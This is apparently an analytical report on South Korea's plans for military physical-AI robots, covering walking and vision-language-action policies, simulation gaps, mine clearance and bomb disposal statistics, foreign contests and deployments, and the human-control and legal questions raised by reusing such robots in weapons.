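| Controller | Climbed the obstacle | Survived the pull |
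|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Built-in | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| CTS | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| HIM | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| DreamWaQ | 0 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

The obstacle was higher than any block in training, so the policy handled a situation at least slightly outside its training. The robot also climbed 85 smooth tile steps, which were more slippery than the lowest friction setting in training. However, 85 steps on similar stairs are weaker evidence than 85 separate trials. The built-in controller also climbed all 85 steps but took 17 seconds longer.

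With 17 successes in 20 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64 to 95 percent. Even at 85 percent, a robot that had to climb five such obstacles in a row would get over all of them only 44 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues also tested the robot outdoors on surfaces it had not been trained on, including snow and sand, and reported a 100 percent success rate. They don't say how many outdoor trials they ran, so it is hard to know how much that figure means.

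A trial of the sensor job would need someone to choose the route, because this policy only follows commands for speed and turning. The team should strap on the real sensor, repeat the same crossing many times, and count damaged sensors as well as falls, because a robot that gets across can still fail the job by shaking its chemical detector until the readings are useless.

### Following an instruction

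A walking policy can get a robot across rubble without any language input. To follow an instruction like "pick up the yellow box and leave the gray one," the robot usually needs a vision-language-action (VLA) model such as Nvidia's GR00T N1, which maps camera images and the instruction to movements.

The model first converts the images and words into lists of numbers. A large network combines them, linking "yellow box" to the right part of the picture, and then produces the next few movements of the arm or hand. Developers usually start with a network already trained on large collections of images and text, so it can recognize a yellow box before it has controlled a robot. They then train it on teleoperated demonstrations, using a loss like the one for imitation learning.

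A humanoid could combine this with reinforcement learning, using one policy to keep its balance and a VLA model to guide its arms. The two need close coordination, because reaching for a heavy object shifts the robot's weight.

The hardest task for a VLA model is handling combinations of scenes, objects and actions that were absent from its training, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). How much these combinations reduce performance varies a lot between experiments. In *DAM-VLA* (2026), a robot arm picked up and placed objects successfully 91.4 percent of the time in familiar conditions. It still succeeded 82.2 percent of the time with new backgrounds, new objects and distracting items in view.

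Other results are lower. *VLaRL* (2026) left an existing VLA model unchanged and trained a second, smaller policy in simulation to correct its movements. It then tested the combination on a real robot with objects that the smaller policy had never handled. The robot pushed the right star or triangle block in 16 of 40 trials with the VLA model alone and in 23 with the corrections. In cup stacking, the corrections raised the number of successes from 22 to 25 of 40. The gain of three could easily be luck, and the gain of seven is only moderate evidence that the corrections help. The idea is still attractive for Pangyo because a team could improve a robot's movements without retraining a very large model.

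Longer tasks give a robot more chances to fail. If a task has ten steps and the robot gets each one right 95 percent of the time, it completes the whole task only 60 percent of the time. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) tested longer tasks with real robots, running each task ten times. Its model, VLAct, averaged 92.5 percent on short, familiar tasks with one arm. On longer sequences, some of which replaced every object with an unfamiliar kind, such as a toy chicken or a pepper, VLAct scored 82.5 percent, while a similar model without the same preparatory training scored 47.5 percent. These scores were weighted, probably to credit partly finished work, so VLAct may have completed fewer than 82.5 percent of the sequences. The weaker model often missed objects or couldn't recover after a bad grasp.

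Entirely new tasks are harder than new objects. The VLA model π0.5 averaged a 24 percent success rate on unseen tasks in tests for *Embodied Interpretability* (2026). It could close a microwave without having practiced, but it failed to close a laptop or turn on an oven. Its success rate on practiced tasks also varied, from 100 percent for taking meat off a grill to zero for fitting a part onto a square peg. The Army could learn very little from an average score about whether such a robot could do a particular job.

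A VLA model may also ignore its instruction altogether. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a small trial in which a robot faced the same four objects every time, so only the instruction showed which of six tasks it should do. The original model made the same motion whatever the instruction and scored zero. A modified version scored 50 percent with the standard wording and 40 percent with rephrased instructions. This failure is easy to miss if each test scene contains only one sensible thing to do, so a Pangyo team should put several similar objects in front of a robot and change only the instruction.

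### Why mud, smoke and explosives are hard to simulate

The simulation-to-reality gap is the drop in performance when a policy trained in simulation runs on a real robot. If a robot crosses simulated rubble in 95 percent of attempts and real rubble in 70 percent, the gap is 25 percentage points.

A large number of simulated trials can't reveal this gap. *Stand, Walk, Navigate* (2025) tested how well a wheeled four-legged robot recovered from disturbances in 100,000 simulated trials. The robot recovered in 93.4 percent of trials on flat ground and an average of 90 percent on irregular terrain. These are precise estimates of how the policy performs in the simulator, where all of the tests took place. The 20 real attempts at Wu and colleagues' obstacle are better evidence of how a physical robot would cope. *Stand, Walk, Navigate* trained its policies on a single gaming graphics card, so Pangyo's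 processors should easily handle this kind of work.

Some of the gap between simulation and reality comes from wrong values in the simulator. The real motor may be weaker than the simulated one, or the floor more slippery. Domain randomization handles these errors fairly well if the true value is within or near the training range. It works less well when the simulator leaves out an effect entirely, because there is no value to vary.

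Simulators for legged robots commonly treat the ground as a hard surface with some friction and bounce, but mud gives way under a foot and then grips it as the robot tries to lift it. Mud's behavior also depends on how much water it contains and how many footsteps have already churned it up.

Loose soil poses a similar problem because the ground moves. Engineers can calculate the motion of every grain, but a cubic meter of sand with 1-millimeter grains contains roughly a billion, so doing this for thousands of robots at once would be far too slow. They can instead use simpler formulas for how soil resists a foot, but these require measurements from the particular soil. The Go2's outdoor runs on sand suggest that a robust policy can sometimes manage without an exact model, at least at shallow depth and for a light robot.

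Smoke barely affects a robot's legs, but it can block its cameras and scatter its lidar beam. It also drifts and changes thickness. It is easy to add gray haze to a simulated camera image, but much harder to make the camera and lidar fail together realistically. A robot can walk without either sensor, as Wu and colleagues showed, but it can't find a casualty or recognize a shell without them.

Simulating explosives is difficult because it is hard to know what would set them off. An old shell's sensitivity depends partly on its internal corrosion and damage, and nobody can safely measure it by striking live shells, so the simulator has to use a guess. Engineers could heavily penalize every hard contact, but the robot might then learn to stay too far away to do its job. Inert replicas with the right shape and weight are a better way to practice handling, though they can't show how close a real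 shell would have come to exploding.

The center's plan to collect operating data could help make simulators more accurate. Suppose a robot crosses a muddy test track while a computer records its joint angles and motor currents. Engineers could run the same commands in the simulator and adjust the simulated ground until the results match the recordings. A few hours of good recordings from Army training areas might be more useful than a very detailed virtual battlefield that models mud inaccurately.

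Researchers are also trying to replace some of the handwritten physics with a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after a movement. *World Action Planner* (2026) tested this on a real robot that had to place cans in a container. An AI planner without a world model succeeded only 10 percent of the time because it couldn't predict that the can would hit the rim. The researchers then added a world model trained mostly in simulation and updated with recordings of ten failed attempts. Success rose to 70 percent for one can and 60 percent for another. With the world model, the robot could reject a bad movement before making it, which would be useful when working near a bomb.

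World models can also generate training data. Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026) reports Nvidia's claim that the model can produce rare or dangerous scenes, such as robot collisions, that would be expensive or unsafe to record repeatedly. But a generated scene can look convincing and still get the forces wrong, and a video of a foot sinking into mud doesn't show how hard the mud pulls on it.

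### NC AI's simulator for Korean defense

The simulator that NC AI and Hyundai Rotem are building for ADD is meant to address this gap. ADD chose the two companies in May 2026 for the project, which also includes a modular robot. NC AI belongs to the game company NC, and Hyundai Rotem makes military vehicles and robots. Nearly all public information about the project comes from the two companies.

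The simulator will use a digital twin, a virtual copy of a robot and its surroundings. Engineers could repeatedly test different missions and environments before sending out a real robot, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Rotem Wins Consecutive National Physical AI Projects*. The robot is to have four legs with detachable wheels and carry equipment such as an arm or an explosives detector. If it loses contact with a central server, it should still be able to make decisions with its onboard computer. The Pangyo center has a similar kind of machine in mind, though neither company linked the project to Pangyo when announcing it.

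NC AI will develop the world model. The company says robots will use it to practice under realistic physical laws and changing conditions, and that the results will become training data (Asia Business Daily, *NC AI and Hyundai Rotem Selected for National Physical AI Project*). It also plans to create large sets of artificial data for military robots with the tools it uses to build 3D game worlds (조, 2026, *네이버도 NC AI도 뛰어들었다…떠오르는 신시장 '국방 AI'*). Another game company, Krafton, signed an agreement with Hanwha Aerospace in March 2026 to develop physical AI.

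Game developers have relevant skills, since they know how to build large landscapes quickly and run many moving objects in them. But a game only has to look right to a player, who will never notice if the friction of a wet stone is off by half, while the same error would affect a robot's footing.

NC AI's main evidence so far is a world model it released in March 2026. Many earlier systems generate a video of what might happen, then use a second model to interpret the video and choose a movement. Inven Global's *NC AI Wins National Defense Physical AI Project with Hyundai Rotem* reports that NC AI says its model skips the video and derives the movement from the compressed internal numbers that would have produced the video. This should help a robot react more quickly.

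Lee reported that, according to the company, the model came close to the success rates of Nvidia's Cosmos on 18 core tasks with about a quarter of the processors. Digital Today describes this more narrowly as a quarter of the processors needed to fine-tune the leading models. The saving is therefore in training, and doesn't show how much computing a robot would need in the field. Nvidia has since released Cosmos 3, so the comparison is with an older version.

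It is unclear whether the model works outside a simulator. Digital Today illustrated the results with a predicted video beside footage of a robot moving in a simulator, which suggests that NC AI did at least some of its testing there. According to Asia Business Daily's *"The Core of Robot Intelligence"... NC AI Demonstrates World Foundation Model*, the company also trained the model on a large amount of data from a physics engine, the part of a simulator that calculates forces and motion. If the engine simulates mud inaccurately, a model that learns only from its output will probably repeat the error. NC AI would need recordings from real ground to correct this.

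NC AI seems to recognize the problem. In July 2026 it agreed to work with CMES Robotics (씨메스로보틱스), which has experience running robots in factories and warehouses. They plan to use data from those sites for training and simulation, then put the trained models on robots. The partners still regard obtaining training data and moving from simulation to reality as major challenges for physical AI, according to 문 (2026), in *NC AI-씨메스로보틱스, 피지컬 AI 기술 협력 위한 MOU 체결*. Warehouse data should help robots learn to grasp boxes, but it will contain few examples of climbing over broken concrete.

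## How well robots clear mines, handle bombs and carry supplies

Remote-controlled machines on wheels or tracks can already do parts of all four jobs planned for Pangyo's robots: mine clearance, bomb disposal, chemical reconnaissance and moving supplies. Walking robots have mostly not gone beyond trials. They do better on stairs and steep ground, but the Army could get better results from a simpler machine for much of this work.

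### Mine clearance

Soldiers still clear many mines by hand. An engineer sweeps a metal detector over a narrow strip of ground, marks each signal, then probes the soil at a shallow angle and digs until the object is visible. If it is a mine, the team usually blows it up in place. This is slow partly because the detector also reacts to nails, shell fragments and drink cans. It can also miss mines that contain very little metal, such as North Korea's wooden box mines. Newer detectors add ground-penetrating radar, which sends radio waves into the soil and picks up reflections from buried objects, including wooden and plastic ones.

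In a war, engineers may need a safe lane through a minefield within minutes, and they accept some risk to get it. The South Korean Army's K600 armored vehicle clears lanes by pushing mines aside with a plow. It is far quicker than a person with a probe, but soldiers ride inside it, and a heavy tracked vehicle can't reach many of the steep, wooded slopes near the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ).

Hanwha Aerospace has also developed a smaller remote-controlled robot for the military that can search for mines and remove other explosives. Remote control already provides most of the safety benefit, since nobody has to stand over the mine. Autonomy would mainly save labor, because the robot could follow a search pattern by itself, map the signals and alert the operator only when it found something.

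A legged robot could climb over fallen trees that would stop a small tracked one, but its feet could set off mines. The M14, a small plastic mine that South Korea has used widely, can go off under about 9 kilograms. A 15-kilogram robot trotting on two legs at a time puts about 7.5 kilograms on each foot, and the force of each step adds to that. An 85-kilogram humanoid would put far more than 9 kilograms on each foot. Either robot would have to detect every mine before stepping on it.

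Drones avoid this problem because they don't touch the ground. They are good for finding mines on the surface of an open field, which a tracked machine can then dig up or destroy. Legged robots make more sense under trees, where a drone would struggle to hold a detector just above the soil.

### How many mines a good detector misses

Suppose a one-hectare field contains 200 buried mines. If a detector finds each mine with probability p, it leaves an average of 200 × (1 − p) behind. The chance that it leaves none is p²⁰⁰.

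| Detection rate | Mines left on average | Chance that none are left |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | Less than one in a billion |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.6% | 0.8 | 45% |

The United Nations long used 99.6 percent as a benchmark for clearing land for civilians. Even at that rate, the field is slightly more likely than not to still contain a mine. The detector would have to find about 99.97 percent of the mines to have a 95 percent chance of leaving none.

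Sweeping twice may help less than expected. If each sweep independently found 90 percent of the mines, two sweeps would find 99 percent. But if the 20 mines missed on the first sweep are wooden ones that the detector can't sense, the second sweep will miss them too. A robot with two different sensors could therefore be more useful than one that repeats the same search.

False alarms largely determine how long the work takes. The figures below assume that one team needs ten minutes to check each signal and works six hours a day. For simplicity, they include a signal for each of the 200 mines.

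| False alarms per 100 square meters | Signals to check | Hours | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 67 | 11 |
| 10 | 1,200 | 200 | 33 |
| 50 | 5,200 | 867 | 144 |

The team could make the detector less sensitive, but it would then miss more mines. Using AI to sort the signals involves the same trade-off. If the AI correctly dismisses 90 percent of the false alarms in the table's worst case, the job takes about 19 working days instead of 144. But if it also wrongly dismisses 1 percent of the mines found by a detector that catches 99 percent of them, about four mines stay in the ground instead of two.

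Four missed mines might be acceptable in a lane cleared in wartime, but not in a field that a farmer is about to plow. The Army would have to decide how many misses are acceptable in each situation before anyone at Pangyo could judge whether such a model was good enough.

### Explosive ordnance disposal

A bomb disposal team usually clears people from the area, then sends in a small tracked robot with cameras and an arm. The operator can use the robot to inspect the device, move it, or break it apart with a charge or water jet placed beside it. If the robot can't reach the device or handle it precisely enough, a technician in a heavy protective suit has to walk up to it.

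These robots are a mature technology. In 2018 the US Army was already running a contest for 3,000 backpack-sized robots to defuse bombs and scout enemy positions. The contract was worth almost half a billion dollars (WBUR, 2018), or up to about $167,000 per robot. South Korea is planning a similar investment, with 169.9 billion won proposed for explosives robots in 2027. A walking robot from Pangyo would therefore have to do something these machines can't.

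Four-legged robots could help on stairs. Some tracked robots can climb them, but they struggle in cluttered stairwells and on narrow landings. South Korea has already experimented with four-legged robots for counterterrorism (Łysoń, 2026, *Przyszłość wojny właśnie dostała nogi. Armia USA wybrała robota-żołnierza do najgorszych misji*). Hyundai Rotem and Rainbow Robotics supplied the Army with such robots for a trial in 2024. With an arm attached, they are probably the closest existing Korean machines to the bomb disposal robots the Pangyo center has in mind.

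Better hands might be more valuable than legs. An operator who sees a shell only through a camera can't easily tell how hard the gripper is squeezing it. The American company RAS Labs has built fingertip sensors that detect pressure, an object's shape and whether it is slipping, according to Internetua's *Військові США обрали найкращих бойових роботів-гуманоїдів* (2026). Engineers could put similar sensors on ordinary tracked robots, so the Army could use them without waiting for a reliable humanoid.

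Autonomy could also help with small parts of the job, such as holding the robot's arm steady, stopping when it detects an unexpected force, or backing away if it loses radio contact. A technician would still decide whether to move the shell or destroy it, since that depends on things like what is nearby and how old the fuze looks.

Some explosives are in places where legged and tracked robots are of little use. *AUGV expands Marine Corps EOD capability in Arctic Edge 26 exercise* (Riveracamacho, 2026) reports that US Marines at the 2026 exercise in Alaska practiced with uncrewed underwater systems that help them deal with explosives in surf and very shallow water. South Korea has coastlines on three sides, so its forces have reason to want similar equipment.

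### Chemical reconnaissance

Troops looking for poisonous chemicals wear masks and sealed suits and carry handheld detectors. The suits trap body heat, so in a Korean summer soldiers can work in them only briefly before they need a break. The Army also has armored vehicles that sample the air outside while the crew stays in a protected cabin.

This may be the best early job for a legged robot. Contaminated air doesn't poison it, and its mistakes are usually less dangerous than in bomb disposal, since a fall may cost the Army a detector but won't set off a shell. Contaminated buildings and subway stations also have stairs and doors, which suit a machine with legs and arms. A drone can cover open ground more quickly, but its rotors disturb the air it is trying to sample, and it can't get through a closed door.

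Radio reception is often poor indoors, so a remote-controlled robot could get stuck a few rooms in. A more autonomous one could continue its search or retrace its steps until the signal returned. Any robot would need decontaminating afterward, which is much harder for a humanoid with dozens of moving joints than for a sealed wheeled robot.

A contest in Beijing in August 2026 tested humanoids on similar emergency work. Only three of 12 humanoid teams completed a simulated firefighting mission, all within 30 minutes, according to eWeek's *23 Humanoid Robot Teams Test Firefighting Skills* (2026). Ten days later, at the same games, a humanoid ran 100 meters in under nine seconds, faster than any human sprinter has (AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026)). Speed on a flat track is evidently a poor guide to how well a robot will perform in an emergency.

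### Moving supplies

Trucks carry military supplies most of the way to the front, and soldiers often carry them the last stretch on foot. South Korea has tested small uncrewed vehicles for this stretch. Hyundai Rotem delivered two six-wheeled vehicles, each able to carry about 200 kilograms, to the Army for a trial in 2021. Łysoń reports that the military plans to introduce uncrewed vehicles to carry ammunition, supplies and wounded soldiers in 2027 and 2028.

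Few robots carry weight better than wheeled ones. A platoon of 30 soldiers who each drink five liters of water a day needs 150 kilograms of water daily. One of Hyundai Rotem's vehicles could bring that in a single trip, while a humanoid that carries 15 kilograms would need ten trips.

Heavy-lift drones are improving too. At a contest that ended on 9 August 2026, an electric helicopter from AVIDrone set an early benchmark by lifting 3.8 times its own weight, according to DARPA's *Lift Challenge results* (2026). At that ratio, a 20-kilogram drone could lift 76 kilograms and bring the platoon's water in two trips. The humanoid can carry about 0.18 times its own weight if it weighs 85 kilograms. The gap is large, even though a contest flight is easier than a supply run in bad weather under fire.

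Legs are most useful on the last few hundred meters of a mountain path. Aptima, an American company that develops software for legged robots, says these robots can cross more complex terrain than wheeled or tracked machines but are still much less capable than animals. Four legs suit heavy loads better than two because they make the robot more stable, and carrying loads doesn't require free hands.

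The US Marine Corps tested the LS3, a four-legged robot that could carry about 180 kilograms of supplies. It shelved the robot in 2015 because the engine noise would have given away the Marines' position. Electric motors solve the noise problem, but batteries limit how far a robot can carry a heavy load uphill.

Warehouse work might be an easier place to start, because a depot has flat floors, good light and no enemy jamming. On 7 August 2026 General Kim Ho-bok, who heads the Army's Second Operations Command, met officials from KIRIA, the state institute that promotes the robot industry, to discuss robots for logistics and supply. They agreed that robots should assist with repetitive and physically demanding work, according to 정 (2026), in *KIRIA-육군 제2작전사령관, 국방분야 피지컬 AI기반 로봇전환 확산 간담회*. Depot robots wouldn't protect anyone from shellfire, but they could free up soldiers sooner than robots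 that have to cross a battlefield.

### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine has used ground robots in combat on a much larger scale than South Korea has tested them. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in April 2026 that the robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months. Most are remote-controlled vehicles on wheels or tracks. They bring food and ammunition forward and take wounded soldiers back, because small attack drones have made it extremely dangerous to drive a truck near the front.

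The number of missions doesn't show how many robots got through. In November 2025 Ukraine's 1st Separate Medical Battalion described the rescue of a wounded soldier stranded for 33 days. Six attempts to reach him with robots had failed. On the seventh, an armored vehicle called Maul hit a mine, kept going on a damaged wheel, and brought him back in an enclosed capsule after a trip of about six hours.

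That rescue is a good argument for simple, sturdy robots. A walking robot that lost a foot to the same mine would probably have fallen over. The unit also needed robots it could afford to lose, and six failures with humanoids would be very expensive. But much of the front in Ukraine is flat, while the land along the DMZ is mostly hills, so legs could be more useful there than in Ukraine.

The American startup Foundation Future Industries has begun testing humanoid robots in Ukraine as well and has a $24 million Pentagon contract, according to Humanoid.guide's *Pentagon Engages Humanoid Robot Startups for Defense*. The robots can inspect and transport weapons, and the company intends to start with support work. The tests are evidence of military interest, but they don't show that humanoids can complete thousands of supply runs.

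### The US Army's humanoid contest

The US Army's xTechHumanoid contest is a better guide to what military humanoids can do now. The Army opened it to companies and nonprofits in August 2025 and received 103 proposals. It chose ten finalists, and nine of them demonstrated their technology at Marine Corps Base Quantico in Virginia on 9 and 10 September 2026 (SUN MEDIA, 2026, *美國陸軍機器人競賽評選贏家 推進人形科技軍事探索*). The Army named five winners on 11 September.

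Alex, a robot from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), was the only complete humanoid among them. Łysoń gives IHMC's figures:

| Feature | Alex |
|---|---|
| Height | 179 cm |
| Weight | 85 kg |
| Speed | Over 1.5 meters per second |
| Battery life | Over 2 hours |
| Continuous load | Over 15 kg |

At 1.5 meters per second, Alex could walk 10.8 kilometers in two hours, so in theory it could deliver a load up to 5.4 kilometers away and return. Its real range is probably shorter, because carrying weight uphill uses more power and the robot would need some charge in reserve. Alex's weight was still an estimate in November 2025, when IHMC's Robert Griffin told LocalPulse (2025) that he thought the body could become much lighter.

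Alex has 29 joints and some ballistic protection, and combines AI with human control, according to TechSpot's *US Army backs humanoid robot with ballistic protection for future battlefield missions* (2026). Łysoń points out that it is unclear how much the armor can stop. More armor would also make the robot heavier, so it would need a bigger battery, which would add still more weight.

Alex showed limited autonomy in the demonstration. *장병 대신 위험 임무…美 육군 '로봇 병사' 시험* (이창민, 2026) reports that an operator steered the robot by remote control and that it used a shovel by performing a motion it had already learned. Clearing an unfamiliar pile of rubble would be a much harder test.

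Alex has also walked on gravel, uneven ground and slippery surfaces outside the laboratory. Reports of these tests and of the contest don't include success rates, the number of attempts or a list of failures. They show that Alex can do some useful things, but the Army couldn't use them to estimate how often it would fail on a real mission.

The other four winners make components or software. ACEs Group works on energy storage, Hydroplane works on power generation, RAS Labs makes the fingertip sensors, and Velocity Explorations turns a commander's intentions into specific robot actions. Aptima also worked on a contest entry, software for moving over complex terrain (*Army xTechHumanoid Competition Highlights Aptima’s Fully Autonomous Robot Mobility Research* (2026)), but did not win.

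The original rules allowed up to two winning humanoids and three winning subsystems, according to Hepburn (2025) in *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers*. The Army appears to have chosen one humanoid and four subsystems. Perhaps only one humanoid was good enough, or the Army decided it needed better parts more urgently. SUN MEDIA reports that the military group behind the contest will next work on power and energy limits, which fits the second explanation.

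The contest offered up to $490,000 in prizes and $1.25 million for follow-on contracts. The 2018 contract for small tracked robots was worth hundreds of times more. The Army hasn't announced a date for buying or fielding Alex.

Its wheeled and tracked robots are further along. At a separate contest in Germany in March 2026, UNEX, an uncrewed support vehicle, was one of five winners, and its maker gained access to a ten-year contract (Defence Blog's *U.S. Army awards XTech win to ABRIS DG unmanned support vehicle*). Another company, Overland AI, will send autonomous vehicles to units of the 1st Cavalry Division for soldiers to assess. The company said that an earlier contest had exposed "brittle technology" because soldiers ran the missions (Defence Blog's *U.S. Army picks Overland AI for autonomous ground vehicles*). Overland had good reason to praise a contest it won, but its experience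 gives some support to Pangyo's plan to involve soldiers in trials.

### Where a human shape helps

The best reason to build a humanoid is that people have designed so much equipment for human bodies. Door handles, ladders, vehicle pedals and tools are all made for a person of roughly normal size with two hands. A humanoid could in principle use them as they are.

South Korea's Navy tested a humanoid robot as a ship's helmsman in July 2026. The robot, PIBOT, which researchers at KAIST first developed to fly aircraft, responded to commands and operated a helm built for a person, Łysoń reports. Steering is a sensible way to test a humanoid on a ship, because the robot doesn't have to walk far or cross rough ground. But for permanent use, connecting a computer directly to the ship's controls would probably be cheaper and more reliable.

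Some of Pangyo's missions suit a humanoid robot better than others. A humanoid makes sense for opening different kinds of doors in a contaminated building, because nobody can modify the doors beforehand. It makes much less sense for hauling water along a road. In bomb disposal, a tracked base with two good arms might provide most of a humanoid's benefit with less risk of falling on the bomb.

### What Korean companies need

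The Army intends to use robots for DMZ patrols, guard duty and transport. In December 2026 it planned to create a future strategy department with a division for robots and physical AI, and it is building digital copies of its training grounds where robots can learn. This gives Korean robot companies a growing market, but they face obstacles including radio frequencies, field testing and standardization (김명희, 2026, *국방으로 넓어지는 로봇 시장…주파수·실증·표준화 등 과제*).

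If 20 remote-controlled robots each send video at 4 megabits per second, their unit needs 80 megabits per second of radio capacity, in an area where its own radios are busy and an enemy may be jamming them. More autonomous robots would need less, because they could send a short message or a single picture when they needed help. Korean arms manufacturers are also working on robots that can continue a mission after losing contact.

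Companies also need places to test robots repeatedly under military conditions. To be 95 percent confident that a robot fails in fewer than 1 percent of attempts, engineers need about 300 trials in a row without a failure. At six trials a day, that takes 50 working days, and any failure means more testing. A startup is unlikely to have its own minefield or chemical training site, so it depends on the Army for access.

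Because there are no common standards, the Army may not be able to connect one company's mine detector to another company's robot. The Army could publish shared rules for power, data and physical connections, so that a unit could replace a broken arm or add a better sensor without buying a new robot. Companies that already sell complete systems might resist this, because their customers could switch suppliers more easily.

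Small companies would benefit the most. Few can afford to develop a whole military robot, but many already make motors, gears, sensors or controllers that they could adapt for the Army. Jang Hee-seong, a professor at Wonkwang University, advises them to focus on modules instead of finished products and to push for open interfaces. Four of the five winners of the American contest supplied parts or software, which gives his advice some support. But a small company can't build a module for many different robots until there are standards for how those robots connect to it.

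## Human control, weapons and the law

The robots planned for Pangyo would do support jobs, but engineers could reuse much of their technology in a weapon. South Korea's main AI law exempts AI made only for defense, and the center does not appear to have published any rule on how people must control its robots. The law of war still applies to the Army, and South Korea has backed several non-binding international declarations on military AI.

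### What carries over to a weapon

Korean military thinking makes little distinction between Pangyo's protective missions and the "combat systems" in Jhoo's headline. In *AI 윤리기준을 고려한 국방 AI 적용 가속화 방안 연구*, a master's thesis on defense AI, 이상열 (2024) groups scouting, attack, clearing obstacles and carrying supplies in one category of uncrewed systems, which includes four-legged robots.

Movement transfers most easily from unarmed to armed robots. A robot that can carry ten kilograms of water across rubble can probably carry a weapon of the same weight. Firing a gun would disturb the robot's balance, so engineers would have to retrain the walking policy, but they wouldn't have to start from scratch.

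| Technology | Use in a support robot | Reuse in a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Walking and navigation | Reaching a platoon or a contaminated building | Mostly carries over |
| Radio links and remote control | Keeping the operator at a distance | Mostly carries over |
| Object recognition | Finding shells and obstacles | The method carries over, but the model needs new data |
| Careful handling | Lifting a shell without jolting it | Mostly irrelevant |
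| Judging whether an attack is lawful | Not needed | Has to come from somewhere else |

Recognition is the hardest case to classify because finding shells in camera images takes much the same methods as target recognition, the planned specialty of the Air Force's hub at Yangjae. But an error rate that is acceptable for a supply robot could be disastrous in a weapon.

Suppose an area contains 20 military vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones. A model recognizes 95 percent of the military vehicles and misclassifies 1 percent of the civilian ones as military. It flags 19 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones, so about a third of the vehicles it flags as targets are civilian. If the model guides a supply robot, those 10 errors might cause unnecessary detours.

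Even perfect recognition wouldn't be enough to comply with the law of war, which protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight and requires commanders to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack. Finding a shell doesn't require interpreting intentions, so training a robot for that task teaches it almost nothing about these judgments.

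### A supply vehicle joins a targeting network

The Gereon, a small tracked vehicle from the German company ARX Robotics, shows how quickly a support robot can take on other roles. ARX says it can carry up to 500 kilograms, and its modular design lets users add machine guns or grenade launchers, according to *ARX Robotics unveils Gereon UGV, details upcoming collaboration with RENK* (Santos, 2025). An ARX executive told the defense publication Janes that Ukrainian forces have used the Gereon to deliver supplies, watch the enemy, carry weapons and evacuate up to three wounded soldiers at a time.

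The British Army tried the Gereon as a scout in Kenya in 2025. Soldiers used it to find an armored vehicle and send the vehicle's position to headquarters, so that a loitering munition, a drone that circles before diving into its target, could hit it, according to *UGVs put to the test* in the Army magazine *Soldier*. Calibre Defence's *Haraka Storm* reports that the target was an imitation vehicle and that headquarters carried out the attack. An ARX paper in the German parliament's public lobby register also describes the arrangement as "man-in-the-loop".

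A year later, two Gereons returned to Kenya and became the first ground robots to join ASGARD, the British Army's AI-enabled targeting network. They identified targets and sent the information to the network. ARX says this made it ten times faster to find a target, decide what to do and act (West (2026), in *ARX robot first to plug into British Army’s ASGARD network*). One battalion also used a Gereon as a remote sentry on a supply route.

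These robots didn't need to carry a weapon to take part in an attack. *20km 앞서 적 찾아내고, 아군 보호한다…英 육군 AI에 연결된 무인 지상 로봇* (마, 2026) describes their change from remote supply carts to forward reconnaissance posts. A chemical reconnaissance robot from Pangyo could change roles similarly. It already has to travel ahead of the troops with cameras and send back what it finds, so connecting it to a targeting system might take little more than new software.

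The tenfold figure comes from the company, and West doesn't give the times behind it. The figure also doesn't show how long a person had to think. Suppose the process used to take 20 minutes, including two minutes for an officer to check the target. If the process is now ten times faster, it takes two minutes in total, and a two-minute check would leave no time for the other steps. So either the check was a very small part of the original process, or the officer now has less time for it.

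### Degrees of human control

People who study autonomous weapons usually distinguish three levels of human control. With a person "in the loop", the weapon can't attack until someone approves. With a person "on the loop", it can attack by itself, but someone watches and can stop it. With nobody in or on the loop, it chooses and attacks its targets, and no one can intervene.

South Korea has argued about this distinction for nearly two decades because of the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that Samsung Techwin (now Hanwha Aerospace) developed for the Demilitarized Zone in the 2000s. It could detect an approaching person and demand a password. The company maintained that a soldier had to approve any shot, but some reports also described an automatic mode, and nobody could tell by looking at the gun whether a shot needed approval.

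A person in the loop can exercise useful control only if they have enough time and information to reject the machine's suggestions, and a commander who won't punish them for doing so. An operator who has approved a hundred correct suggestions may barely look at the next one, especially with only a few seconds to decide.

### The exemption in the AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, its general AI law, took effect on 22 January 2026 with an enforcement decree, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The law's strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, which could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Companies that supply it must, among other things, manage its risks and have people supervise it.

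The Act lists the areas in which AI can count as high-impact, including medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring and the use of biometric data in criminal investigations (CSET translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). Weapons aren't on the list, but the government can add areas by decree.

Adding weapons would probably make little difference, because Article 4 exempts defense. English summaries disagree about how far the exemption goes:

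- NYCU, a Taiwanese university, describes it as covering AI "developed or used solely" for defense or security.
- Chambers' *A New Era for AI*, from a publisher of legal guides, has "developed and used exclusively" for those purposes.
- Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* mentions only AI "used solely" for them.

The Korean text joins "developed" and "used" with a centered dot, which can mean either "and" or "or", so the translators had to choose.

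The choice between the two readings could matter for Pangyo, since the defense ministry wants to adapt civilian technology. For example, a company might train a walking model for warehouse robots and then sell a copy to the Army. The Army's copy would be exempt if AI has to be either developed or used only for defense, but not if both are required, because the company developed the model for warehouses. A model trained in Pangyo's secure zone to recognize unexploded shells would probably be exempt under either reading.

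The warehouse company might not notice much difference, because a robot that carries boxes probably isn't high-impact AI anyway. But South Korean police are developing four-legged patrol robots and systems that track people by face and movement, according to APC (2025), a civil-society report on AI and human rights in South Korea. If they combined the robots with the tracking systems to pursue suspects, the result could fall under the biometric category. A legged robot that began as an Army project might therefore face stricter rules if the police adopted it.

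The exemption also depends on the enforcement decree, which must specify which defense AI is exempt. The government issues the decree and can change it without a vote in parliament. It amended the decree on 20 July 2026 to fill in the details of changes to the Act, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*.

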